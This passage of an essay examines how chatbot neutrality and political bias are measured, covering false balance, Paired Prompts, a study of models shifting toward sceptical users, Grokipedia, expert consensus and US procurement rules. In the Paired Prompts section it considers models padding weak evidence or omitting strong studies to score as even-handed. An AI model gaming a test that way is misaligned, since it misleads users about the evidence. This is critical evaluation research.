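If 97% of sources on the cause of global warming accept the human role, a 300-word answer that divides its space in proportion gives other views nine words, enough to mention that a few scientists disagree but not to explain why. Koehler suggests testing whether readers judge the consensus more accurately when they see expert comments in proportion to the number of experts on each side. For the carbon tax statement, that would mean showing comments from about 46 economists in favour for each one against. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) describes how broadcasters can apply this more loosely, by inviting more defenders of the consensus than deniers to a discussion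 or by warning the audience in advance that equal numbers would be misleading.

Under another option, which could be called consensus first, the answer says what most specialists think and then reports the dissent as a minority view. Koehler traces this approach to the journalism researcher Sharon Dunwoody, and quotes similar guidance from the BBC's governing body and the US broadcaster NPR. It is easier to grade than due weight, because the grader only has to check whether the answer describes the consensus correctly and labels the dissent. Readers learn that there is a disagreement and how lopsided it is. The experiments on climate change suggest that stating the consensus explicitly works.

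Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found no evidence that messages about the climate consensus backfire among conservatives. This counts against the worry that sceptical readers will resent being told what experts think and become more sceptical. A better objection is that a strict version of the rule would require a chatbot to mention dissenters on every question, including the shape of the Earth. The rule makes more sense if it applies only where some specialists still dissent.

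The last option is to require balance only on the value part of a question and to score the factual part for accuracy. A second count in Boykoff and Boykoff's study shows why the distinction matters. Of 367 articles about what to do about global warming, 78% gave roughly equal attention to different courses of action, from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. Boykoff and Boykoff treated this as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action. *boykoff revisited* (2008), a commentary on the study, accepts that false balance was a real problem but objects that the study confuses scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do.

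The objection is a good one, because what to do about warming depends partly on values. An article that balanced arguments for mandatory and voluntary measures could be entirely fair if it got the science right. But under the rule, a chatbot can leave out reasonable doubts and still get full marks if the grader checks the factual part only for false claims.

### One answer under all four rules

In September 2025 President Trump warned pregnant women not to take paracetamol, sold in the United States as Tylenol, because of a supposed link with autism. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of the controversy, criticises news reports that presented the president's warning and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. The dispute is a useful test case because the evidence favours one side but is not quite complete, and because the question involves both facts and values.

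Suppose a user asks whether paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism and whether the government should warn women against it. A chatbot might answer:

> Taking paracetamol during pregnancy probably doesn't cause autism. Some studies found slightly more autism among children whose mothers took it, but a Swedish study of about 2.5 million children found no link when it compared siblings. Most specialists doubt that the drug causes autism, although a few think a small effect is possible. Supporters of a warning say officials shouldn't wait for proof when children may be at risk. Opponents say a warning could frighten women out of treating a fever, which can harm the baby.

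| Rule | Does paracetamol cause autism? | Should the government warn against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Fails: the answer takes a side and rebuts only the studies that found a link | Passes: each side gets one argument and 17 words |
| Due weight | Depends on how the grader measures weight | Doubtful: major medical bodies opposed the warning, so equal space may be too generous to it |
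| Consensus first | Passes: it says what most specialists think and labels the dissent | No verdict, unless specialists agree on the policy |
| Balance on values only | Passes: the claims are accurate | Passes: the answer gives a reason for each side |

Due weight is the hardest rule to apply here. I read the answer as plainly favouring "no", but 21 of the 47 words in its factual part (45%) describe evidence or opinion for the weaker view, that there is a link. A grader that measured weight only by word count would probably fail the answer for false balance, while one that also considered the opening words and the order of the evidence would probably pass it.

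Suppose the chatbot replaces the factual part with "Some researchers say it does, and others say it doesn't." The answer would score higher on equal treatment but lower on due weight and on consensus first. It might even pass a simple accuracy check, since both halves of the sentence are true. Training a chatbot to do well on equal treatment would favour this less informative version.

A sensible test would combine two of the rules, applying the consensus-first rule to the factual part of a question and the balance rule to the part about values. The consensus-first rule would stop a chatbot from giving a flat "no" that leaves out the remaining doubt about paracetamol, which an accuracy check alone might allow. The balance rule would stop it from treating the specialists' view of the drug as an answer to how cautious a government should be.

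### When Paired Prompts could reward padding

Paired Prompts tests whether a chatbot treats matching requests from opposing sides equally. Anthropic says it looks for similar "strength of evidence" in the two answers, which is fair only if the evidence for both sides is similarly strong.

Most economists think that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing. Suppose one user asks a chatbot for research supporting that view, and another asks for research supporting the opposite view. An honest chatbot might give the first user six good studies that found a reduction and the second user two weak ones that found none. A grader that follows its instructions should mark the pair of answers as uneven.

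To pass, the chatbot could look for better research supporting the weaker side, but there may not be any. It could also pad the weaker case with poor studies, leave out those studies' flaws, or omit some of the good research supporting the stronger side. Each of these would make the two answers more alike and less informative. The pressure to pass can also favour the right. Most US studies find that immigrants commit less crime than people born there, so a chatbot would be pushed to exaggerate the evidence that they commit more.

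How much this matters depends on how many pairs are lopsided. If honest answers would differ in 5% of the pairs and the grader always noticed, an honest chatbot couldn't score above 95%. Anthropic's recent models score 98% or 99%. The test may contain few lopsided pairs, which is plausible because it is mostly about policy. The grader may also overlook differences that reflect the evidence, or the models may make their answers more alike than the evidence warrants. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

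A defender of the test could reply that a user who asks for an argument has asked for one side. Anthropic wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints on request, in terms that people who hold them would recognise and support. A student who is assigned a side in a debate needs a good speech even if the chatbot disagrees with that side. This reply is strong for speeches, persuasive essays and funny stories. It is weaker for the test's requests about research, because someone who asks what research supports a claim presumably wants to know how good that research is.

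Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate on every topic, so the standard for an argument should be the best honest case, and the best honest cases for two sides needn't be equally strong. A grader could compare each answer with that standard instead of with the other answer:

score = (quality of the answer) ÷ (quality of the best honest answer to the same request)

Suppose that on a ten-point scale, the best honest case that rent control reduces supply would earn 9 points and the best honest case that it doesn't would earn 4.5. If the chatbot's answers earn 8 and 4, each gets about 89% of the points that the best honest case would earn, so the chatbot has served the two users equally well. Paired Prompts would compare only the 8 and the 4. The drawback of scoring relative to the best honest case is that somebody would have to write the best honest answers, or at least judge how strong they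 could be, and equal treatment is attractive largely because it avoids that judgment.

### How models respond to sceptical users

A chatbot might state the consensus to a neutral user but give false balance to one who sounds doubtful. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this in 135,000 answers from three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). The questions were about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some dealt with an established finding, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon kept each question the same but made the user sound neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

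None of the models gave a falsely balanced answer on climate change. Llama's use of consensus-asserting phrases (measured as a rate of phrases, not a share of answers) nearly tripled, from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one. Qwen's rate rose by 0.054 while its tone softened, and Mistral's hardly changed. A user who only sounded concerned had almost no effect on any of the models, so they weren't simply reacting to a user with strong feelings.

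The measures behind this finding are weak. Cheon also had a judge score each answer from 0 to 3 for false balance and for faithfulness to the consensus, and those scores barely changed. The change appears mainly in the phrase counts, which can't distinguish an answer that explains the evidence better from one that keeps repeating that scientists agree. In a separate comparison, a judge found Llama's answer to the sceptic more assertive than its answer to the neutral user in 63.6% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. This supports the direction of the effect but suggests it is modest. Cheon mentions checking the judge against people but doesn't report how well they agreed.

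The results also varied by subject. Llama's rate of consensus-asserting phrases rose by 0.133 when sceptical users repeated myths about climate change, but fell by 0.050 when they repeated myths about vaccines. In conversations where the user grew more sceptical over five turns, Llama became less assertive about established climate findings and more assertive in correcting myths. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its average assertiveness fell only from 2.63 to 2.54. Cheon tested few questions this way, so the size of these changes is uncertain.

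Mistral may have kept its answers the same because it barely detected the user's scepticism. Cheon trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The best probes were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Mistral's answers did change under the five turns of pressure.

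It isn't obvious that a test should reward Llama's behaviour. The evidence is the same whoever asks, so under due weight or consensus first, a sceptic and a neutral user should get the same account of it. Llama's shift would also count against it under uniform neutrality, which requires similar answers for different users. But a sceptic may need more explanation, and a good answer to someone who repeats a myth has to address the myth. A better test would check whether the extra text contained reasons. All three models are old and far smaller than the ones behind today's main chatbots, so the study is weak evidence of how those would respond.

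### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its model Grok, and promoted it as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares the two using a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy. Under this definition, a neutral article presents significant viewpoints proportionally, doesn't exaggerate fringe views and doesn't state seriously contested claims as facts.

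The researchers collected Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's articles on 1,394 politicians from 145 countries who had served in government between 2016 and 2023. Four models, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5, rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. On average, they rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. All four models' ratings showed more bias in Grokipedia, though the difference was smallest in Grok's.

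The researchers also compared the ratings with experts' assessments of each politician's party. Grokipedia treated politicians from economically right-wing parties more favourably, by 0.22 points for each standard deviation to the right, while Wikipedia showed no such pattern. Wikipedia was slightly more favourable to politicians from parties that support gay rights, and Grokipedia was slightly less so. After accounting for differences between judges, party ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% of the variation in Wikipedia's.

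The judges differed in strictness, with Claude rating 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%. All four gave the same rating to 24% of articles, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.40. Without Claude's ratings, the gap between the encyclopedias in the share of articles rated biased falls from about 9 percentage points to 6, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The researchers haven't yet checked the ratings against people's.

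The audit's definition mentions proportion and fringe views, but the audit provides little information about due weight. The judges gave each article a single label for its stance towards the politician, so an article could describe a minister in neutral terms, spend ten paragraphs on a fringe theory the minister believes, and still pass. When the researchers removed the definition from the instructions and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the labels stayed the same. They reasonably take this as evidence that the definition didn't favour Wikipedia. It also suggests that the wording about proportion and fringe views had little effect on the labels.

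An accurate article can also be labelled as biased. The instructions describe "strongly biased against" as predominantly negative framing with a consistently critical tone. If a court has convicted a politician of stealing public money, an accurate article may be mostly negative, and a judge rating the article could mistake that for bias. This matters less when comparing the encyclopedias, because both cover the same people, but it makes the 39% and 29.7% hard to interpret on their own as measures of bias.

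To test for due weight, the judges would have needed a record of which views appear in reliable sources on each disputed point and how common each view is among those sources. They had only the article and what they had learned in training. An evaluator could supply such a record for a small set of disputes, such as the paracetamol question, and have specialists agree on it before any model wrote an answer. The grader could then check whether each view got roughly the prominence it deserved, and whether a reader would come away with the right idea of how much support it has.

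## Is agreeing with expert consensus a way of taking sides?

A grader that checks for due weight needs specialists to say how much support each view has, and most accuracy tests rely on experts too. If experts lean towards one party, a chatbot that agrees with them will lean the same way and score higher on tests that measure accuracy against expert consensus.

### The case against deferring to experts

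US scientists are more Democratic than the country as a whole. In a 2009 Pew survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 81% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 12% were Republicans or leaned Republican. A shared outlook can affect a field's conclusions even if everyone in it is honest. For example, researchers may look harder for mistakes in a result they dislike than in one they expected.

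Experts also sometimes use their authority to support value judgments. In June 2020, more than 1,200 US health professionals signed a letter supporting protests against racism despite the risk of spreading COVID-19. The letter added that this support didn't extend to protests against stay-at-home orders. Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections a protest will cause, but they have no special expertise in whether the cause justifies those infections, so a chatbot that presented the letter as a scientific finding would have taken a side.

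A consensus can also be wrong, as it was about the cause of stomach ulcers, or form before there is much evidence. A chatbot that defers to experts passes on their errors and any political lean to everyone who asks.

Some researchers think honesty gives a model a political lean and don't object to it. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. Honesty often means agreeing with the best evidence or with expert consensus, and people on the far right are more likely to reject that consensus on climate change and vaccines. But this applies only where the consensus contradicts the right. On rent control, for example, most economists disagree with many people on the left. Much of the rest of the argument is about harmlessness. Hagendorff says developers train models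 to value fairness and avoiding harm, but not loyalty or respect for authority. That may well produce a lean, but the lean would come from the developers' choice of values rather than from the facts.

### The case for deferring to experts

Knowing that experts are sometimes wrong is useful only to someone who can tell when. Suppose a chatbot answers yes-or-no questions and disagrees with the experts on a share d of them. If it is right in a share q of those disagreements, then compared with always agreeing:

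change in accuracy = d × (2q − 1)

Disagreeing with expert consensus improves a chatbot's accuracy only if the chatbot is right more than half the time when it disagrees. A chatbot that disagreed on 10% of questions and was right on 30% of those would score 4 percentage points lower than if it had always agreed. Marshall and Warren were right about ulcers because they had laboratory evidence. Someone who simply distrusted doctors in 1980 would have had no reason to suspect a bacterium, and might have rejected the doctors' good advice too.

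The other reply is that matching one party's beliefs isn't evidence of bias. If one party's politicians started to claim that the Earth is flat, geographers would agree with the other party more often without having changed their minds. Expert opinion could match one party's beliefs more closely because the experts are biased or because the other party is wrong more often. Finding out which explanation is right requires evidence that doesn't depend on the experts' judgment.

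### Does training on truth make a model lean left?

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) using reward models, which score text so that developers can train a chatbot to produce more of what scores well. The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, on each of four datasets of true and false statements, for 12 combinations. The datasets covered facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions that tend to elicit false answers, and 4,000 simple statements written by other models. Very little of this material was political, and the researchers removed the political content they found.

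They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

The table shows the lean on some of the topics, calculated by adding the paper's baseline estimate (−0.050) to its estimate for each topic. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher.

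| Topic | Lean |
|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.232 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 |
| Renewable energy | −0.111 |
| Immigration | −0.101 |
| Climate change | −0.066 |
| Minimum wage | −0.014 |
| Healthcare | +0.017 |
| Taxation | +0.031 |
| Death penalty | +0.151 |

Hagendorff cites this study and suggests that truthful models lean left because scientists agree with liberals on subjects such as climate and public health. The results by topic don't fit that explanation well. The largest lean was on labor unions, and there is no scientific consensus on whether people should support unions. The lean on climate change was barely larger than the baseline. A separate group of reward models did lean strongly on climate, but they were trained on people's preferences, not on true and false statements.

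Fulay and colleagues are cautious about what causes the lean. To check whether word patterns could explain it, they trained a much simpler model that only counts short sequences of words. This model's lean was similar for the 4,000 simple statements but not for the other datasets. They also warn that the reward models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth, that statements written by a language model may carry its biases, and that their idea of politics is centred on the United States. They studied only reward models, so the result may not apply to finished chatbots.

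There seems to be no direct replication. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) also found that larger models leaned further left, using Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that matches voters with parties. However, it didn't test the effect of training models to be truthful.

A more informative test uses questions on which left and right expect different answers and researchers have measured the result. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to predict the direction of thousands of effects reported in leading economics and finance journals. For 878 of these, supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, and the published result matched one side's expectation. The models were right 70.3% of the time when the result matched what interventionists would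 expect and 59.8% when it matched what free-marketeers would expect. Seventeen of the 20 models showed a gap in this direction, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 leaned slightly the other way.

If the models' errors come from a left-leaning prior, scoring them against expert findings penalises the lean instead of rewarding it. But the models may simply have learned which way published findings usually go. The interventionists were right on 507 of the 878 findings and the free-marketeers on 371. A model that made equally many errors in each direction and was wrong on 29.7% of the 507 would be wrong on about 41% of the 371, which is almost exactly the average that Lee and colleagues measured. The study can't show whether findings usually favour the interventionists because of how economies work or because of what economists choose to study and publish.

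### A neutral rule can fall unequally on two parties

Social media companies faced a similar accusation when they suspended more conservatives than liberals for breaking their rules. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US election, half using the hashtag #Trump2020 and half using #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024).

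A difference in what the two groups had shared could explain that gap without bias. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, and by their ratings the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Since fact-checkers might lean left, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, which gave much the same result.

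The researchers then simulated a rule that takes no account of politics. Each time a user shared a link to a site that the balanced groups distrusted, the user had a 1% chance of suspension:

chance of suspension after n such links = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

Someone who shared 10 of these links would have a 9.6% chance of suspension, and someone who shared 40 would have a 33% chance. Under this rule, 2.41 times as many users from the Trump group would lose their accounts, according to Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*. The simulation shows that a neutral rule can produce a large gap, but it doesn't show that Twitter's rules were neutral. David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out that these users don't represent Americans in general, and that the logic would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation.

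Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found a similar gap without using expert ratings. They studied Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections to posts. A correction appears only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Of the 19,569 English-language notes that met this condition between January 2023 and June 2024, 70% were on posts by Republicans. The share was highest on health (82%) and lowest on the economy (64%). Because users wrote and rated the notes themselves, bias among fact-checkers can't explain this gap.

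The same logic applies to chatbots. Suppose people on one side include a false claim in 10% of their prompts, and people on the other side do so in 5%. A chatbot that corrects every false claim will correct the first group twice as often. An evaluator who counted corrections would call it biased. A developer who trained it to correct both sides equally often would have to make it ignore some false claims or dispute some true ones.

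Keeping a claim the same and changing who makes it is a better test of bias than counting how often a model corrects each side. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) did this with social media posts by changing the poster's job. None of the seven commercial models they tested was more likely to doubt a claim from someone with a lower-status job. They cite earlier studies that did find bias, with models judging identical content differently when the speaker's party changed.

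### The origin of COVID-19

These studies suggest that a consensus can favour one party without being biased. It can still be premature, as the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. In March, a widely cited paper in *Nature Medicine* said that no laboratory-based scenario was plausible. President Trump promoted the laboratory theory that spring, and Americans' views on it soon divided along party lines.

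Expert opinion then became more openly divided. In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that a laboratory accident and a natural origin both remained viable. That month, the fact-checking site PolitiFact withdrew its 2020 rating of "Pants on Fire", the lowest it gives, for a claim that the virus was man-made. Studies published in 2022 strengthened the evidence for a natural origin by tracing many early cases to the area around a market in Wuhan that sold live animals. Official opinion in the United States moved the other way, and in January 2025 the CIA said that a laboratory origin was more likely, though with low confidence and reportedly without new intelligence.

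Many tests use a fixed answer key. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes one that scored 15 models against PolitiFact's verdicts on more than 6,000 claims from an 18-year period. If opinion on a claim has moved since the verdict, a model can lose points for being up to date. Suppose a chatbot gives this answer to the question of where COVID-19 came from:

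> Nobody knows for certain. Many virologists think the virus passed to people from animals, but nobody has ruled out a laboratory accident.

The table shows how a strict grader might mark it with answer keys from different dates.

| Source of the answer key | What the key says | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature Medicine* paper, March 2020 | Natural origin; no laboratory scenario is plausible | Fails, for treating an accident as possible |
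| Letter in *Science*, May 2021 | Both explanations remain viable | Passes |
| CIA, January 2025 | Laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence | Doubtful, since it mentions only the virologists' view of what is likely |
| White House website, April 2025 | Laboratory origin | Fails, for treating the question as open |
| World Health Organization's advisory group, June 2025 | Most of the evidence points to animals, but all explanations stay open | Passes |

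The answer fails under the March 2020 and April 2025 answer keys for opposite reasons, although both keys express more certainty than the evidence supported. An up-to-date key wouldn't solve this, because the keys from 2025 contradict each other, so the evaluator still has to decide whether to rely on specialists or on a government.

The early consensus had weaknesses that an evaluator could have noticed at the time. The virus was only months old, and nobody had surveyed the relevant experts, so the "consensus" was really a few prominent publications. People also often treated two claims as one. The *Nature Medicine* paper gave detailed genetic reasons to doubt that anyone had engineered the virus, but those reasons said much less about whether a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory. Messages released in 2023 showed that some of the paper's authors had taken an accident more seriously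 in private. (They say they changed their minds as evidence came in.)

The consensus on climate change has none of these weaknesses, since it rests on decades of work and several independent lines of evidence. The COVID-19 case is therefore a reason to distrust a consensus that is new and unmeasured, but not to distrust every consensus equally.

NewsBench reduces the problem because Wilde and colleagues take each answer's date into account and don't penalize unclear claims. The careful answer should therefore have passed even in March 2020, but a confident claim of a natural origin would probably have passed too.

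### Politically balanced crowds

An evaluator who worries about experts' politics could use ordinary people from both parties instead. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, and 1,128 Americans rated the articles' accuracy after reading only the headline and opening sentences.

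All three fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles, and their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, or 0.56 for political articles. A balanced crowd of about ten people matched the fact-checkers' average rating roughly as well as the fact-checkers matched each other. Ratings from ten people cost about $0.90 per article. A crowd of 26 who also saw the publisher's name rated a true article higher than one that wasn't true 86% of the time.

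A crowd with equal numbers from each party reached verdicts similar to the fact-checkers', which is evidence that the fact-checkers weren't simply expressing a left-wing outlook. It also means that replacing them with a crowd would change few scores. However, judging whether a headline is plausible is easier than judging whether a vaccine is safe. Allen and colleagues also warn that results might differ where the facts are changing fast, as they were early in the pandemic.

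Averaging also works badly for polarised facts. Suppose Democrats give the statement that humans are warming the climate an average accuracy rating of 0.9 out of 1, and Republicans give it 0.4. The balanced average is 0.65, which makes a settled fact look doubtful. Balancing the raters also cancels only errors that run in opposite directions. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that raters overestimated the truth of statements from the Australian Labor Party, and it found no sign that this depended on the raters' own politics. Adding raters from the other side wouldn't have corrected this error.

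If crowds and fact-checkers mostly agree, the best reason to use a crowd may be that people trust it more. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to imagine disagreeing with a panel's decision about whether a post was misleading, then rate the panel's legitimacy on a seven-point scale.

| Who decides | Average legitimacy |
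|---|---|
| Three specialists in the subject, without discussion | 4.17 |
| Three ordinary people with a range of political views, without discussion | 3.61 |
| Thirty such people who pass a knowledge test and discuss the post | 4.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

Republicans trusted experts less than Democrats did, but still preferred them to a basic panel of ordinary people. When the lay panels were large, qualified and able to discuss the post, Republicans preferred them to experts, while Democrats still preferred experts. An evaluator who wants both parties to trust an answer key could therefore have experts and a well-designed lay panel each write one, then look closely at the questions where the two keys differ. Respondents gave algorithms a low rating, so people may also distrust tests that use LLM graders, although they might trust a grader more if they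 knew a panel had set its standards.

### Scoring the strength and date of a consensus

Another option is to grade whether an answer correctly reports what experts think, how strongly they agree, and when they held that view. People who distrust climate scientists can still accept that nearly all of those scientists believe humans are causing global warming. An answer that reports this gives users accurate information without requiring them to trust the experts.

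The evaluator needs a measurement of expert opinion to grade against. For COVID-19, a survey published in 2024 asked 168 experts from various countries how likely each explanation was. On average, they gave a natural origin a 77% chance and a research accident 21%. A simple score would be:

score = 1 − |likelihood the answer attributes to experts − likelihood the experts gave|

An answer stating that experts consider a natural origin about 75% likely would score 0.98. If it described them as almost certain (98%), it would score 0.79, and if it stated that they consider a natural origin 50% likely, it would score 0.73. The score penalises both overstating and understating the consensus, whereas an answer key containing only "natural origin" would reward the overstatement.

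An answer that includes the date of a consensus stays true even if experts later change their minds. For example, "As of March 2020, most virologists who have commented think the virus came from animals, but they have had little time to investigate" was a good answer at the time and is still true. Users can also judge from it how far to trust the consensus, which they couldn't do if the answer were just "natural origin".

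The method has drawbacks. Surveys of experts are rare, and their results depend on who counts as an expert. An average of 77% could mean that everyone is fairly confident, or that most are certain and a few strongly disagree. Someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism wants to know whether they do, not just what doctors think. When a consensus is old and strong, a good answer should state the fact and then mention the agreement as a reason to believe it.

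### Grok and received opinion

xAI has taken the case against deference further than its main competitors. It says it wants Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking", an aim that also appears in US federal rules for buying AI, and Elon Musk has presented Grok as an alternative to chatbots that repeat established opinion. For a time in July 2025, Grok's system prompt told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims after Grok posted antisemitic messages on X.

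Grok has often agreed with the professional fact-checkers it was supposed to be independent of. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied more than 1.6 million requests in which X users asked Grok or another AI assistant, Perplexity, to check a post. On 188 posts that professional fact-checkers also rated, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%), according to Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*. The assistants also rated posts by Republicans as less accurate, as AlDahoul and Zaki note, and conservatives have seen the same pattern in human fact-checkers as a sign of bias.

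Wack and Warren looked at Grok's answers from January and February 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time, so it wasn't simply confirming or debunking whatever people asked about. In a sample of posts that Perplexity could resolve, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones. But Grok named a source or gave a link in only 30% of its answers. In most of the rest, it referred vaguely to reports or searches, which makes it hard for users to check a verdict that departs from the accepted view.

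Results on slant and accuracy don't suggest that this aim has made Grok more neutral or reliable. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that 66.2% of Grok's answers were neutral, the lowest share of any model tested, while 20.4% were liberal and 13.4% conservative. Grok also came last on neutrality and accuracy in NewsBench, and graders found more bias in its encyclopedia, Grokipedia, than in Wikipedia.

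None of these studies tests the central claim that a model can be more accurate than the experts by reasoning independently. A test would require a list of open questions on which Grok and most specialists give different answers, recorded before anyone knows which answers are right. Under the formula for disagreeing with experts, disagreeing would improve Grok's accuracy only if its answers were right on more than half of those questions.

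## How do United States procurement rules separate truth-seeking from neutrality?

xAI uses "truth-seeking" to promote Grok, but the term is also a requirement in US government contracts. Since December 2025, federal agencies buying language models have had to write two duties into new contracts, one of truth-seeking and one of "ideological neutrality". A vendor could meet either duty and breach the other.

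### The two principles

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The order created two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and neutrality, and agencies may buy only language models whose developers followed both.

Truth-seeking means a model must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory".

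Neutrality means models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of a dogma. Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

A false answer to a factual question breaches the truth-seeking principle whatever the developer intended. The neutrality principle depends partly on intent, which a test of answers can't measure. Two chatbots might give identical left-leaning answers about the minimum wage, one because its developer told it to favour workers and the other because of patterns in its training data that nobody chose. They would get the same score on any neutrality test, but only the first developer intentionally encoded a judgment. The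 lean that Fulay and colleagues found in models trained on true and false statements would probably be allowed too, because it wasn't intentionally encoded.

Disclosure also matters more for neutrality than for truth-seeking. The order lets vendors disclose ideological judgments by publishing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A developer that openly told its model to favour free markets could claim the exception for judgments that users can see, though the model would hardly be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool. Such disclosure resembles what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency, which leaves the bias in place. Truth-seeking has no such exception, because disclosing factual errors doesn't correct them.

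The truth-seeking principle differs slightly from agreement with expert consensus, because the order doesn't mention experts or define "reliable information". An official could therefore judge an answer about the origin of COVID-19 by either the scientists' view or the White House's.

### From the order to the contracts

On December 11, 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, turned the order into instructions for agencies in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies had to include both principles in new contracts from that day. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that breached the principles. National security systems and free open-source models are exempt, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget office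 extends it.

Agencies then wrote their own contract terms, and some of them changed what neutrality means.

| Document | Truth-seeking | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Truthful answers that acknowledge uncertainty | No manipulation in favour of dogmas such as DEI, and no intentional partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can see them |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | As in the order | As in the order, but without naming DEI |
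| General Services Administration draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to meet the order's standard | "Commercial efforts" to meet the order's standard, with no exception for judgments that users prompt or can see |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Factual, grounded and accurate outputs, with documented limitations | No party, ideology or viewpoint favoured or disfavoured by default |
| General Services Administration final clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy | No explicit duty, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
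| Pentagon guidance, October 2026 | As in the order | As in the order |

The clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) defines neutrality mainly by a model's output. A model that systematically favours one side breaches the clause even if nobody intended the slant. The clause allows one-sided answers when a user explicitly asks for them.

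The General Services Administration (GSA) runs purchasing contracts that many other agencies use, so its terms apply to a large share of vendors. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), included both truth-seeking and neutrality. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the final clause took effect on October 19 without the ban on partisan judgments. It still requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". They also "must acknowledge uncertainty", a requirement that, read literally, isn't limited to reasonable efforts.

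The Pentagon kept both truth-seeking and neutrality. In a memo dated October 20, its contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, told staff that compliance was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). He supplied three templates: one for choosing which documents to request, one for requesting them from vendors, and one for writing the contract. Staff can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. A company could therefore sell the same model under a Pentagon contract that requires neutrality and a GSA contract that doesn't.

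### What a vendor has to show

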